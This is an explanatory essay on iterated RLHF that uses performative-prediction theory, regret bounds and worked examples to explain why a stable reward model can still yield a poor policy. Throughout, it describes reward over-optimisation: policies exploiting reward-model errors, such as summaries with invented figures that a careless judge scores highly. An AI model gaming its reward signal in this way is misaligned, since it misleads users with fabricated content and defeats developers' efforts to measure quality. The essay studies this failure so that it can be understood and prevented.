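# Why a reward model accurate on its own induced distribution can still yield a bad policy

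## How reward models are retrained, and what a stable reward model is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models towards goals that nobody can write as a formula. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Many developers now repeat these steps in rounds (iterated RLHF), refitting the reward model each time on answers from the latest policy. If the reward model and policy stop changing between rounds, the reward model predicts preferences as well as any model of its kind can on answers from the policy trained on its scores, but those answers may still be bad.

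### The training loop

Take an assistant that summarises news articles. It writes two summaries of the same article, and a judge, human or machine, picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model r, which gives a score r(x, y) to summary y of article x. To get from scores to choices they need an assumption about how people choose. The standard recipe, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set it out, uses the Bradley–Terry model:

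P(judge prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, z) − r(x, y)))

When two summaries have equal scores, the model predicts that the judge is equally likely to pick either. With a gap of 1, it predicts that the judge picks the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the score of every summary of an article doesn't change it. Fitting the model means minimising its log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice.

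The policy then trains on the scores, with a charge for moving too far from where it started. In the form that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, y is a summary drawn from it, and π₀ is a fixed reference policy, usually the assistant as it stood after learning from example summaries. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own summaries, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of parting.

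This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A single substitution shows that, for any policy, the objective on article x equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from that policy to the distribution above. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals that distribution, so that distribution maximises the objective. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy in many small steps, only approximate this solution.

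Suppose an article about a council vote has three possible summaries, and β is 0.5. The numbers below are invented, but the policies follow from the formula.

| Summary | Reference policy | First score | Policy after round 1 | Corrected score | Policy after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but bare | 74% | 0 | 11% | 0 | 29% |
| Correct, with the vote count | 25% | 1 | 28% | 1 | 71% |
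| Fluent, with an invented figure | 1% | 3 | 61% | −1 | 0.05% |

### Why developers refit the reward model

In the first round, the summary with the invented figure appears in only about 2% of the pairs the judge sees. The reward model has little data on it, and perhaps has learned from other articles that judges like specific numbers. Giving the summary a score of 3 barely raises the reward model's average log loss, but it raises the summary's share of the policy's output from 1% to 61%.

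This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) quote in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained policies against a weaker proxy, and tracked the gold score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then fell. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. The proxy score keeps rising while the true reward, meaning how good the answers are by the designers' own standard, falls.

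*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a distribution shift problem. A reward model trained on the first policy's answers is accurate on those answers but inaccurate on the next policy's. The paper concludes that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data, because all of that data describes answers that the trained policy no longer gives.

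So developers collect new comparisons from the current policy. After round 1 in the example, about 85% of fresh pairs include at least one summary with the invented figure. If the judge checks the article and rejects the figure, that summary's score drops when the reward model is refitted (to −1, say), and the next policy almost never produces it. Bai and colleagues proposed this method as "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They were particularly worried about the top of the scale, where their reward models had seen few examples and gave unreliable scores. Data from the retrained policies filled in that range, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained on a fixed dataset.

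Ideally, the reward model would be retrained after every small policy update, but that takes too many resources, so retraining happens in rounds. Each round requires a choice about whether to keep the old comparisons. Dropping them keeps the data current, but once the policy has stopped producing the invented figure, it also leaves the next reward model with almost no evidence that the figure was bad.

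It is reasonable to hope that retraining ends over-optimisation once the loop settles, meaning that refitting returns the same reward model and the same policy. By then, the reward model has been trained on many examples of any answer the policy gives often. If it had overrated such an answer in a way that the labels could reveal and the model could express, refitting would have lowered the answer's score and the policy would have changed. On this view, the policy has no errors left to exploit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) states this hope in roughly these terms, and in its simulations the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over four rounds but did not close. Gauthier and colleagues, however, argue that retraining on the output of a policy that exploits the reward model can reinforce the errors it was supposed to remove.

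### Stability and optimality

The terms for a retraining loop that has settled come from outside language modelling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that change what they predict. If a bank forecasts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The framework centres on a map from each model to the distribution of data that appears once the model is deployed. D(r) denotes the distribution induced by a model r, and Risk(s, D(r)) denotes the average loss of a model s on that distribution.

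- The performative risk of r is Risk(r, D(r)), its loss on its own induced distribution.
- r is performatively stable if Risk(r, D(r)) ≤ Risk(s, D(r)) for every model s in the class under consideration.
- r is performatively optimal if Risk(r, D(r)) ≤ Risk(s, D(s)) for every s in the class.

A reward model r is stable if no other model would have better predicted the data that r produced. Optimality uses the same comparison, except that each alternative model is evaluated on the data it would itself have produced.

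Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast need not have the lowest error. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. (Their set-up also has a mirror-image coin that favours tails.) A forecast of 75% is stable, since publishing it makes the true chance exactly 75%. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is wrong, because the true chance is then only 76.7%, yet its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833. Publishing the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call reducing loss by changing the outcomes steering, as opposed to learning.

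Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. One can collect data under the deployed model, fit the best model to that data, and see whether the deployed model does as well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Certifying optimality would require knowing what data every other model would have produced, which generally can't be learned from current data.

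Wolf and colleagues apply these terms to iterated RLHF in an appendix. The predictor is the reward model. Deploying it means training a policy on it, and D(r) is the distribution of prompts and answers when that policy writes the answers. For preference labels, D(r) has to cover pairs of answers and the judge's choice between them. A reward model is performatively stable if it is unchanged after a full round of optimising a policy against it, sampling answers from that policy, labelling them and refitting the reward model.

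How well the translation fits depends on two assumptions in the definitions. The first is that a model always induces the same distribution, regardless of earlier rounds. This holds if each round restarts the policy from the same reference, but it can fail if each round continues from the last policy. The second is that refitting uses only data from the current policy. A developer who pools comparisons from all rounds is solving a slightly different problem, although once the policy stops changing, comparisons of its answers eventually make up most of the pool.

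The bank's forecast changes whether a given customer defaults, whereas a new summarising policy changes how often a given pair of summaries comes up but not which of the two a fixed judge prefers. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, points out that such reweighting does not change the best predictor, provided that the predictor can take any value at any input and that no input disappears. Reward models have limited capacity and are trained on finite samples, so neither condition can be assumed to hold.

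Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a unique stable point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the induced distribution responds only weakly to changes in the model. Wolf and colleagues doubt that the last condition holds in RLHF, since a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy after PPO. The exact solution above supports their doubt. At β = 0.0001, the value used in their experiments, a difference of 0.001 in score multiplies the odds between two answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. PPO stops well short of the exact solution, and retraining can still converge when the conditions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

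### Four things that "accurate" can mean

Risk, stability and optimality are all defined in terms of a predictor's loss, not the quality of the policy. It is easy to misread "accurate" as describing both.

How low a reward model's loss on the policy's own answers can go depends heavily on how predictable the judge is. If the assistant writes two near-identical summaries and the judge picks at random, no predictor can get below a log loss of 0.69. If the judge favours one of them 95% of the time, the floor is 0.20. Stability instead depends on how the model's loss compares with that of other models in its class on the same data. A reward model with a loss of 0.69 can be stable in the first case, and one with a loss of 0.30 is unstable in the second if another model in its class reaches 0.20.

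Measuring how much the judge approves of a policy requires comparing its summaries with those of another system. When both summaries in a pair come from the same policy, the labels used for refitting cannot show whether the judge likes that policy's work more than last month's. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers to compare systems. Their assistants improved markedly during training, but the assistants' Elo scores (ratings computed from wins and losses) did not match what the reward models had predicted.

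True reward depends on what the article says, whether or not the judge has read it. Regret is the shortfall in true reward against the best available policy, and it can be large even when the other three measures look fine. The first set of scores in the table, 0, 1 and 3, could come from a judge who never opens the article and likes confident numbers. This judge would prefer the invented figure to the bare summary 95% of the time and to the correct vote count 88% of the time, and would prefer the vote count to the bare summary 73% of the time. Those are the Bradley–Terry probabilities for scores of 0, 1 and 3, so with enough labels, refitting returns the same scores and training returns the same policy. The reward model is stable, no predictor could have a lower loss on these pairs, and the judge prefers the new assistant to the old one, but 61% of the summaries contain an invented figure.

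## What accuracy on a policy's own answers guarantees

A judge who never reads the article can be enough to ruin a training loop. But even when the judge reads every article and tends to prefer the better summary, a stable reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. Its prediction loss can be far higher than another reward model would have on the distribution that other model induces. Even if its loss is very low, the resulting policy can miss nearly all the available true reward. A stable reward model does lead to the best policy under some strong assumptions.

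### From stability to low loss

In the biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, the stable forecast is only slightly worse than the best one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any number Δ, they construct a problem with a strongly convex loss and a single stable model. That model has the highest performative risk in its class, exceeding the best model's risk by at least Δ.

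In the one-dimensional version of their construction, a model is a single number θ. Deploying it makes every data point equal to ε·θ (a "point mass"), so ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. The loss of a model θ on a data point z is

loss(z; θ) = −b·θ·z + (γ/2)·θ²

The first part lowers the loss of a model that is large and has the same sign as the data. The second part raises the loss of any large model, and γ sets how sharply. (Miller and colleagues write β for b, but β already stands for the weight of the KL penalty.) Putting ε·θ in place of z gives the performative risk:

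PR(θ) = (γ/2 − ε·b)·θ²

Now let γ and b both be 1, let ε be 0.75, and let θ range from −2 to 2. The performative risk is then −0.25·θ². When a developer deploys θ, the data are at 0.75·θ. The model φ that fits them best minimises −0.75·θ·φ + φ²/2, so φ = 0.75·θ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies θ by 0.75.

| Round | Deployed θ | Data | Loss of deployed model | Loss of refitted model on the same data |
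|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.125 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 | −0.563 | −0.633 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.844 | −0.316 | −0.356 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.633 | −0.178 | −0.200 |
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.084 | −0.003 | −0.004 |

The losses are negative, but only comparisons between them matter. In every row, the refitted model has a lower loss than the deployed one on the current data. Once deployed, it changes the data and has a higher loss than the model it replaced. A developer who compares models only on current data would see ten consecutive improvements.

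The sequence approaches θ = 0. There the data are 0 and the loss of any model φ is φ²/2, so φ = 0 minimizes the loss and the model is stable. Its performative risk is 0, the worst value in the range. The best value, −1, occurs at both ends of the range, and this run started at one of them. If θ could range from −20 to 20, the gap between the best and worst values would be 100.

The example satisfies the usual conditions for retraining to converge. Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be smaller than γ/b, which is 1 here. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ε·b/γ, which is 0.75 here. For any ε between half of γ/b and γ/b, retraining on this problem converges reliably to the worst model available.

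A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues limits how far a stable model can be from an optimal one, but the limit is too loose to rule this out in the example. If the loss is strongly convex, every stable model lies within 2·L·ε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Here L is 2, because θ is at most 2 in size, so the bound is 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3. The stable model is at 0, so every model in the class is within 2 of it and satisfies the bound.

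The bound is informative when feedback is weaker. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.4, which excludes most of the range. The performative risk is then 0.4·θ², which is lowest at 0, so the stable model is also the best one. Miller and colleagues point out that in this example the bound stops excluding anything at ε = γ/(2b), the same feedback strength at which the stable model changes from the best to the worst. A developer would therefore need some idea of ε before relying on the theorem, and with a small KL weight a slight change in the reward model can move the policy a long way.

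Even the performatively optimal reward model, which has the lowest prediction loss on the answers of the policy it induces, may induce a bad policy. If a policy mixes sound summaries with gibberish, many of the judge's choices are easy to predict, so the reward model's loss is low even though nobody would want that policy. Relating prediction loss to true reward requires a separate argument.

### From low loss to high true reward

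Take a single prompt. Let π be the current policy and π* a better one, let r* be the true reward and r the reward model, and write E_π[·] for an average over answers drawn from π. The regret is E_π*[r*] − E_π[r*]. Adding and subtracting what the reward model predicts for each policy splits this into three terms:

regret = E_π*[r* − r] + (E_π*[r] − E_π[r]) + E_π[r − r*]

The first term is how much the reward model underestimates the better policy's reward. The middle term is the better policy's predicted reward minus that of the current policy, π. It can't be positive, because training chose π for having the highest predicted reward. The last term is how much the reward model overestimates π's reward.

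Let e be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the policy's own answers, √E_π[(r − r*)²]. The average error is never larger than the root-mean-square error, so the last term is at most e.

The first term is an average over answers from π*, which the reward model's training data may barely contain. It can be rewritten as an average over the current policy's answers, provided that each answer carries the weight w = π*(y)/π(y), the factor by which the better policy gives it more often:

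E_π*[r* − r] = E_π[w·(r* − r)] ≤ √E_π[w²] · e

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. The average of w² under π is the same as the average of w under π*. Call that average C. Then

regret ≤ (1 + √C)·e

C is the coverage coefficient, and *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it the same way. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical and grows without limit as the current policy gives less probability to the answers that the better policy would give. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, C is 1 divided by the current policy's probability of that answer. C is then 4 if the current policy gives that answer a quarter of the time, and 10,000 if it gives it once in ten thousand attempts.

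Labelling more of the policy's answers can reduce e but doesn't change C, because the definition of C doesn't involve the reward model. A developer also can't determine C from the policy's own samples, since it depends on a better policy that nobody has yet.

A policy can have high regret even when the reward model's error on that policy's own answers is small. Suppose the assistant gives a correct but minimal summary of a council vote 99.99% of the time and includes the vote count 0.01% of the time. The true rewards are 0 and 1, but the reward model scores both summaries at 0, so training favours neither. The error e is √0.0001 = 0.01. Only one pair in 5,000 contains both kinds of summary, so the reward model's log loss is about 0.00002 above the lowest that any predictor could reach. By ordinary standards, this reward model is very accurate. But a policy that always included the vote count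 would get an average true reward of 1, while the current one gets 0.0001, so the regret is 0.9999. The bound is (1 + 100) × 0.01 = 1.01, which is nearly exact here.

The derivation leaves out the KL penalty, which matters in practice. With the penalty, the middle term can be positive, but it is at most β times the amount by which the better policy's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds the current policy's. We can either add this amount to the bound or subtract the penalty from the true reward of both policies. With the second approach, the original bound holds for the penalised regret.

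Training may also stop well short of the maximum, even with an accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to most of what the initial policy writes, the objective is almost flat, so both the predicted and the true reward rise slowly. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely may produce a better policy in the same training time.

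The reward model may also be off by a constant, since comparisons only reveal differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score makes e larger but leaves the policy alone. In the decomposition, the first term falls by 5 and the last rises by 5. It is fairer, then, to subtract the average error before measuring anything. If s is the standard deviation of the error over the policy's own answers, the first and last terms together equal the average of (w − 1) times the centred error, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

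regret ≤ √(C − 1)·s

For the vote-count example, this is exactly 0.9999. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) centres the error within each prompt in the same way before using prediction error to bound regret.

Developers measure log loss, though, while s is an error in scores. A small log loss limits s less tightly than one might hope. Suppose that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model on the true reward, and let L be the reward model's excess log loss, which is its average log loss on pairs from the policy minus the lowest average any predictor could reach. If the reward model predicts probability p for a choice whose true probability is p*, the excess on that pair is at least 2(p − p*)². Converting an error in probability to an error in scores means dividing by the slope of the logistic curve, which flattens quickly away from zero. Averaging over pairs gives s ≤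 √L / (2·slope), with the slope taken at the largest gap between any two scores.

With gaps of at most 1, s is at most about 2.5·√L. The factor of 2.5 rises to 11 for gaps of up to 3, and to 11,000 for gaps of up to 10. A judge makes almost exactly the same choices when the gap is 6 as when it is 10, so the labels give very little information about which gap it is. A similar factor, e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R, appears in a guarantee that Huang, Li and colleagues quote for learning from a fixed set of preferences.

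### How pessimistic the bound is

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can avoid the upper bound's factor of √C in general. For a fixed base policy and prompt, an algorithm is given a reward model whose root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers is e. The algorithm may draw any number of answers and look up their scores and probabilities. For any such algorithm, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible for that base policy, there is a true reward and a reward model with this error for which the algorithm's regret is at least ¼·√C·e. For C = 10,000 and e = 0.01, as in the vote-count example, the regret is at least 0.25.

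Older results about learning from fixed data support the same conclusion, though they often use a stricter coefficient, the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities instead of the average ratio. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) that a finite value of this coefficient is both necessary and sufficient. The number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to the coefficient when it is finite, but no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that produced the data when it is infinite. For preference data, *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) explains that a reward model trained only on the output of poor policies had no examples of good output to learn from, so there is no guarantee that it will recognise good output.

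However, these are worst cases, because they allow the reward model's error about the vote count to be unrelated to its scores for other summaries. Real reward models generalise. If a model scores summaries partly by whether they contain the key facts, an error about vote counts would probably also show up as errors about dates and names, and the labels would correct it.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a coefficient, due to Zhan and colleagues (2023), that takes this into account. It is based on errors in the difference between two answers' scores. For each reward model in the class, the model's average error on comparisons between the better policy and a baseline is divided by its root-mean-square error on the comparisons in the data. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. If every model that is wrong about the better policy is also visibly wrong on the data, the coefficient can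 be small even when C is very large. Computing it requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have, so they have to hope that the reward model generalises in the right way.

A large error doesn't imply large regret. Doubling every score makes a reward model badly wrong, but without a KL penalty the best policy stays the same. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, which shifts the policy step by step towards answers that score above its current average. The proofs cover simple policies with one prompt and exact gradients.

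Some errors are harmless in this setting. If the reward model gives an answer a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average, training generally won't raise the answer's probability, so the mistake seldom matters unless the answer was the best one. A wrong score also has a negligible effect on training of a limited length if the answer is rare enough, and it must be rarer for longer training. In the council-vote example, a wrong score took the invented figure from 1% of summaries to 61%, but that calculation used the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, which a short training run may never approach. Rarity limits the effect of correct scores too. If the policy almost never includes the vote count, it will hardly learn to include it in a short run, even with the true reward.

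Other errors help the policy improve. A mediocre answer that the policy already gives often can gain probability and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that scores this answer too low keeps the policy from concentrating on it, so the true reward rises faster than it would if the policy were trained on the true reward.

Shang and colleagues then built versions of ranking accuracy (the share of comparisons in which the reward model puts the right answer first) that give more weight to harmful mistakes. Across three families of language models, these measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. So a developer can't tell from e alone whether regret is high or low, and the bound usefully limits regret only when C is moderate.

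### What retraining adds

In the lower bound from Huang, Block and colleagues, the reward model's error is averaged over a fixed distribution, the base policy's answers, regardless of which answers the algorithm later chooses. This setting describes a single round of RLHF. The same decomposition shows what changes when the reward model is accurate on the trained policy's answers instead.

In a single round, both the better policy and the trained policy differ from the reference policy that supplied the labelled answers, so each needs its own coverage coefficient:

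regret ≤ (√C_better + √C_trained)·e₀

Here e₀ is the error on the reference policy's answers, and the two coefficients measure how well the reference policy covers the better policy and the trained one. In the council-vote example, a policy that always gives the vote count has a coefficient of 4, because the reference policy gives that summary 25% of the time. The policy after round 1 has a coefficient of about 37, nearly all of it from the invented figure. The square roots of these coefficients are 2 and 6.1, so most of the danger in that round comes from the reward model overestimating answers that training has just made common.

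Huang, Block and colleagues observed this without any training. For each grade-school maths problem, they drew N answers from a language model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. As N grew, the accuracy of the chosen answers first rose and then fell, while their scores stayed high. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours those that the reward model overrates.

If the reward model is accurate on the trained policy's own answers, the factor of 6.1 becomes 1. The reward model then overestimates the current policy by at most e, no matter how far the policy has moved from the reference. The hope that retraining ends over-optimisation is therefore partly justified.

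Accuracy on a policy's own answers gives no comparable guarantee for the answers that a better policy would give. Coverage of those answers now depends on the current policy instead of the reference policy, which can improve or worsen it. In the example, coverage improves because the share of summaries with the vote count grows from 25% to 71% over two rounds, which lowers C from 4 to 1.4. If an early reward model had scored the vote count too low, that share would have fallen, C would have risen, and the next batch of labels would have contained less evidence of the mistake than the previous one.

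*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to fit the reward model to the current policy's answers without collecting new labels. The method keeps the original comparisons but weights them. For each answer in a pair, it divides the current policy's probability by the original policy's, and the pair's weight is the product of the two ratios. In the council-vote example, a pair in which both summaries contain the invented figure would get a weight of about 3,700. Weights of that size make the estimate noisy when labels are few, and the paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. In experiments on summarisation and chat, the method produced better policies than standard RLHF. The paper notes that even a correctly reweighted reward model will not necessarily lead to an optimal policy. It also counts *The Perils of Optimizing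 Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) among the works that attribute over-optimisation to distribution shift.

Neither a lower bound for a fixed distribution nor a worst case for one round proves that repeated labelling and refitting will settle on a bad policy. If a flawed reward model pushes the policy towards new answers, the labels on those answers may expose the flaw. An error persists only if refitting the reward model on the new labels does not remove it.

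### When stability is enough

Suppose that all of the following hold:

- The policy gives every possible answer to every prompt a positive probability.
- The class of reward models contains the true reward.
- The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the true reward as the scores.
- The developer has unlimited labels, so that refitting finds the reward model with the lowest expected loss on the current distribution.

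Suppose also that training solves the KL-penalised problem exactly. Then any stable reward model equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the policy trained on it is the best one under the KL penalty.

The proof starts with a single pair of answers, y and z, to a prompt. Let p* be the true chance that the judge picks y, and p the reward model's estimate of it. The expected log loss on this pair is the label entropy, which is unavoidable, plus the KL divergence between p* and p. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only when p = p*.

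The true reward belongs to the class and predicts p* on every pair, so its average loss over pairs from the current policy is the average label entropy. A stable reward model has the lowest average loss in its class on this distribution, so its loss must also equal the average label entropy, and its KL divergences must average to zero. No divergence is negative and every pair has positive probability, so each divergence must be zero. The reward model therefore predicts the judge's chances correctly on every pair, even the rarest.

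The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so equal chances mean equal gaps in score:

r(x, y) − r(x, z) = r*(x, y) − r*(x, z) for all y and z

Rearranging shows that r(x, y) − r*(x, y) is the same for every answer y. Call this constant c(x). It may differ between prompts, but it makes no difference to the policy, as Lee and colleagues note. In the exact solution π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), the constant multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), and cancels. Scores of 5, 6 and 4 lead to the same policy as scores of 0, 1 and −1. The policy trained on r is therefore the policy that training on the true reward would have given. ∎

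This policy is the best under the KL penalty, but another policy can have a higher average true reward. If the true rewards of the three council-vote summaries are 0, 1 and −1, the policy after round 2 is already the exact solution to the penalized problem, and its average true reward is 0.71. A policy that always gave the vote count would average 1. The gap exists because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and perfect knowledge of the true reward doesn't reduce it.

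The proof also makes little use of stability. It only requires the current policy to give every pair some chance of coming up, and the reference policy usually does that too. With unlimited labels on the reference policy's answers, the first reward model would match the true reward up to constants, and a second round would be unnecessary. Iterated RLHF is therefore useful only when some of the premises fail. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* accordingly assumes that the human reward generally lies outside the class of reward models when it argues that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

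In theory, the premise about positive probability is the easiest to satisfy. Language models choose each token with a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so every answer has some probability. But a finite dataset can still miss rare answers. The invented figure appears in 0.05% of summaries after round 2, so 10,000 pairs would include about ten that contain it. If an answer had a probability of one in a billion, 10,000 pairs would almost certainly not include it, and the reward model's score for it would depend entirely on generalisation from other answers.

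The other premises can fail no matter how many labels the developer collects. A reward model may be too simple to reproduce the true reward, so fitting common answers makes it misjudge others. The judge may prefer confident mistakes to correct summaries, or make choices that are inconsistent with giving each answer a single score. A policy may also narrow to answers that are easy to judge, which lowers the reward model's loss while removing most alternatives from the labeled data.

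## Good answers the policy no longer produces

Refitting a reward model corrects overrated answers much more reliably than underrated ones. Training makes an overrated answer, such as the summary with the invented figure, common enough for the judge to see, so the new labels can lower its score. The policy avoids an answer that the reward model scores too low, so the judge rarely or never sees it and the new labels contain nothing that would raise its score.

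### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 5. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 0. The reference policy produces each answer a third of the time.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Predicted reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy with no KL penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy at β = 1 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
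| Policy at β = 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0.0000002% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy is greedy and always gives the highest-scoring answer, B. Every pair then consists of B and B, the judge picks at random, and every possible reward model, including the true reward, has a log loss of 0.69 on these pairs. A tie is enough for stability under the definition from Perdomo and colleagues, so the wrong reward model is stable. The regret is 3, and more labels on B will not change the stability or the regret. Refitting from scratch might give C a better score by luck, but C's score has no effect on the loss.

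At β = 1, refitting the reward model corrects the error. A batch of 10,000 answers makes 5,000 pairs, and about 820 of them compare C with A or B. The reward model predicts that C will beat B 12% of the time, but the judge picks C 95% of the time. One refit brings C's score close to 5, and the next policy gives C about 94% of the time.

At β = 0.1, C has a probability of about 2 in a billion, so with 10,000 answers per batch, only about one batch in 50,000 would include it. C disappears abruptly as β falls. A typical batch has about three copies of C at β = 0.25, but most batches have none at β = 0.2.

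Now suppose the reward model makes an equally large error in the other direction, scoring B and C correctly but giving A a 6. At β = 1 the policy produces A 72% of the time and C 27%, and the judge prefers C in 98% of the comparisons between them, so A's score soon falls. As β shrinks, an overrated answer takes up more of the data and an underrated one drops out.

Even an overrated answer's score can stay uncorrected if the policy gives no other answer, because comparing identical answers provides no information. Developers can avoid this by taking one answer in each pair from another source, such as the reference policy. In the three-answer example, this would also correct C's score, because a third of the reference policy's answers are C. It would help much less if the reference policy almost never gave C.

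### Unlimited labels and the labels one has

With unlimited labels, the wrong reward model at β = 0.1 would not be stable under refitting, because the example meets all the conditions of the earlier proof and only the true reward (up to a constant) is stable. But the true reward fits the policy's own pairs only slightly better. About 4 pairs in a billion compare C with B. On those pairs the wrong model's expected log loss is 1.84 higher than the true reward's, which raises its average loss over all pairs by 0.000000008. A developer who labels 5,000 pairs per round would wait about 50,000 rounds, on average, for the first pair containing C. Until then the wrong model fits every label as well as the true reward does, so it is stable on the developer's data and no practical test of its loss would distinguish the two.

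In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) find the same difference between unlimited and finite data. They study a learner whose environment changes in response to its policy, as when pedestrians change their behavior around a self-driving car. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough and the learner can work out the new environment exactly after each deployment. With a finite number of recorded runs, the proof also needs an assumption about overlap, because the learner sees the new environment only through the actions of the policy it has just deployed.

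When rewards change in response to the policy, even unlimited data wouldn't guarantee the best policy. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions, *a* and *b*. Always choosing *b* is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Choosing *b* three quarters of the time and *a* otherwise earns slightly more, because using *a* makes *b* more rewarding. A fixed judge doesn't react to the policy this way, so the regret in the three-answer example comes entirely from uncollected labels.

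### Earlier versions of the trap

Control engineers described this problem in the 1970s. An adaptive controller runs a system whose behaviour depends on an unknown parameter. At each step it estimates the parameter by maximum likelihood from its observations, then acts as if the estimate were correct. Borkar and Varaiya studied this procedure in *Adaptive Control of Markov Chains* (1979), for systems with finitely many states and a finite list of candidate parameters that includes the true one. They proved that the estimate converges, but not necessarily to the true parameter. Its limit gives the same behaviour as the true parameter under the control then in use, but may give different behaviour under any other control.

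Engineers call this the problem of closed-loop identification. If a controller never runs a boiler at full power, it collects no data on the boiler's efficiency there, so a wrong estimate of that efficiency can last forever. This can happen even when the true value is among the candidates the controller considers and the data from other power levels are unlimited. In the three-answer example, C's score corresponds to the efficiency at full power, and always answering B corresponds to never running the boiler at full power.

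Fudenberg and Levine described a counterpart in game theory in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their own beliefs, which only have to be right about situations that arise in play. Suppose a firm stays out of a market because it expects the established seller to start a price war, when the seller would not. Because the firm never enters, it never learns that it was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine worked out when such equilibria lead to different outcomes from Nash equilibria. With three or more players, for example, two of them can act indefinitely on incompatible beliefs about what the third would do, because neither makes a move that would reveal it.

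The same mechanism can harm patients while a standard measure of accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all of its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the treatment would have helped these patients.

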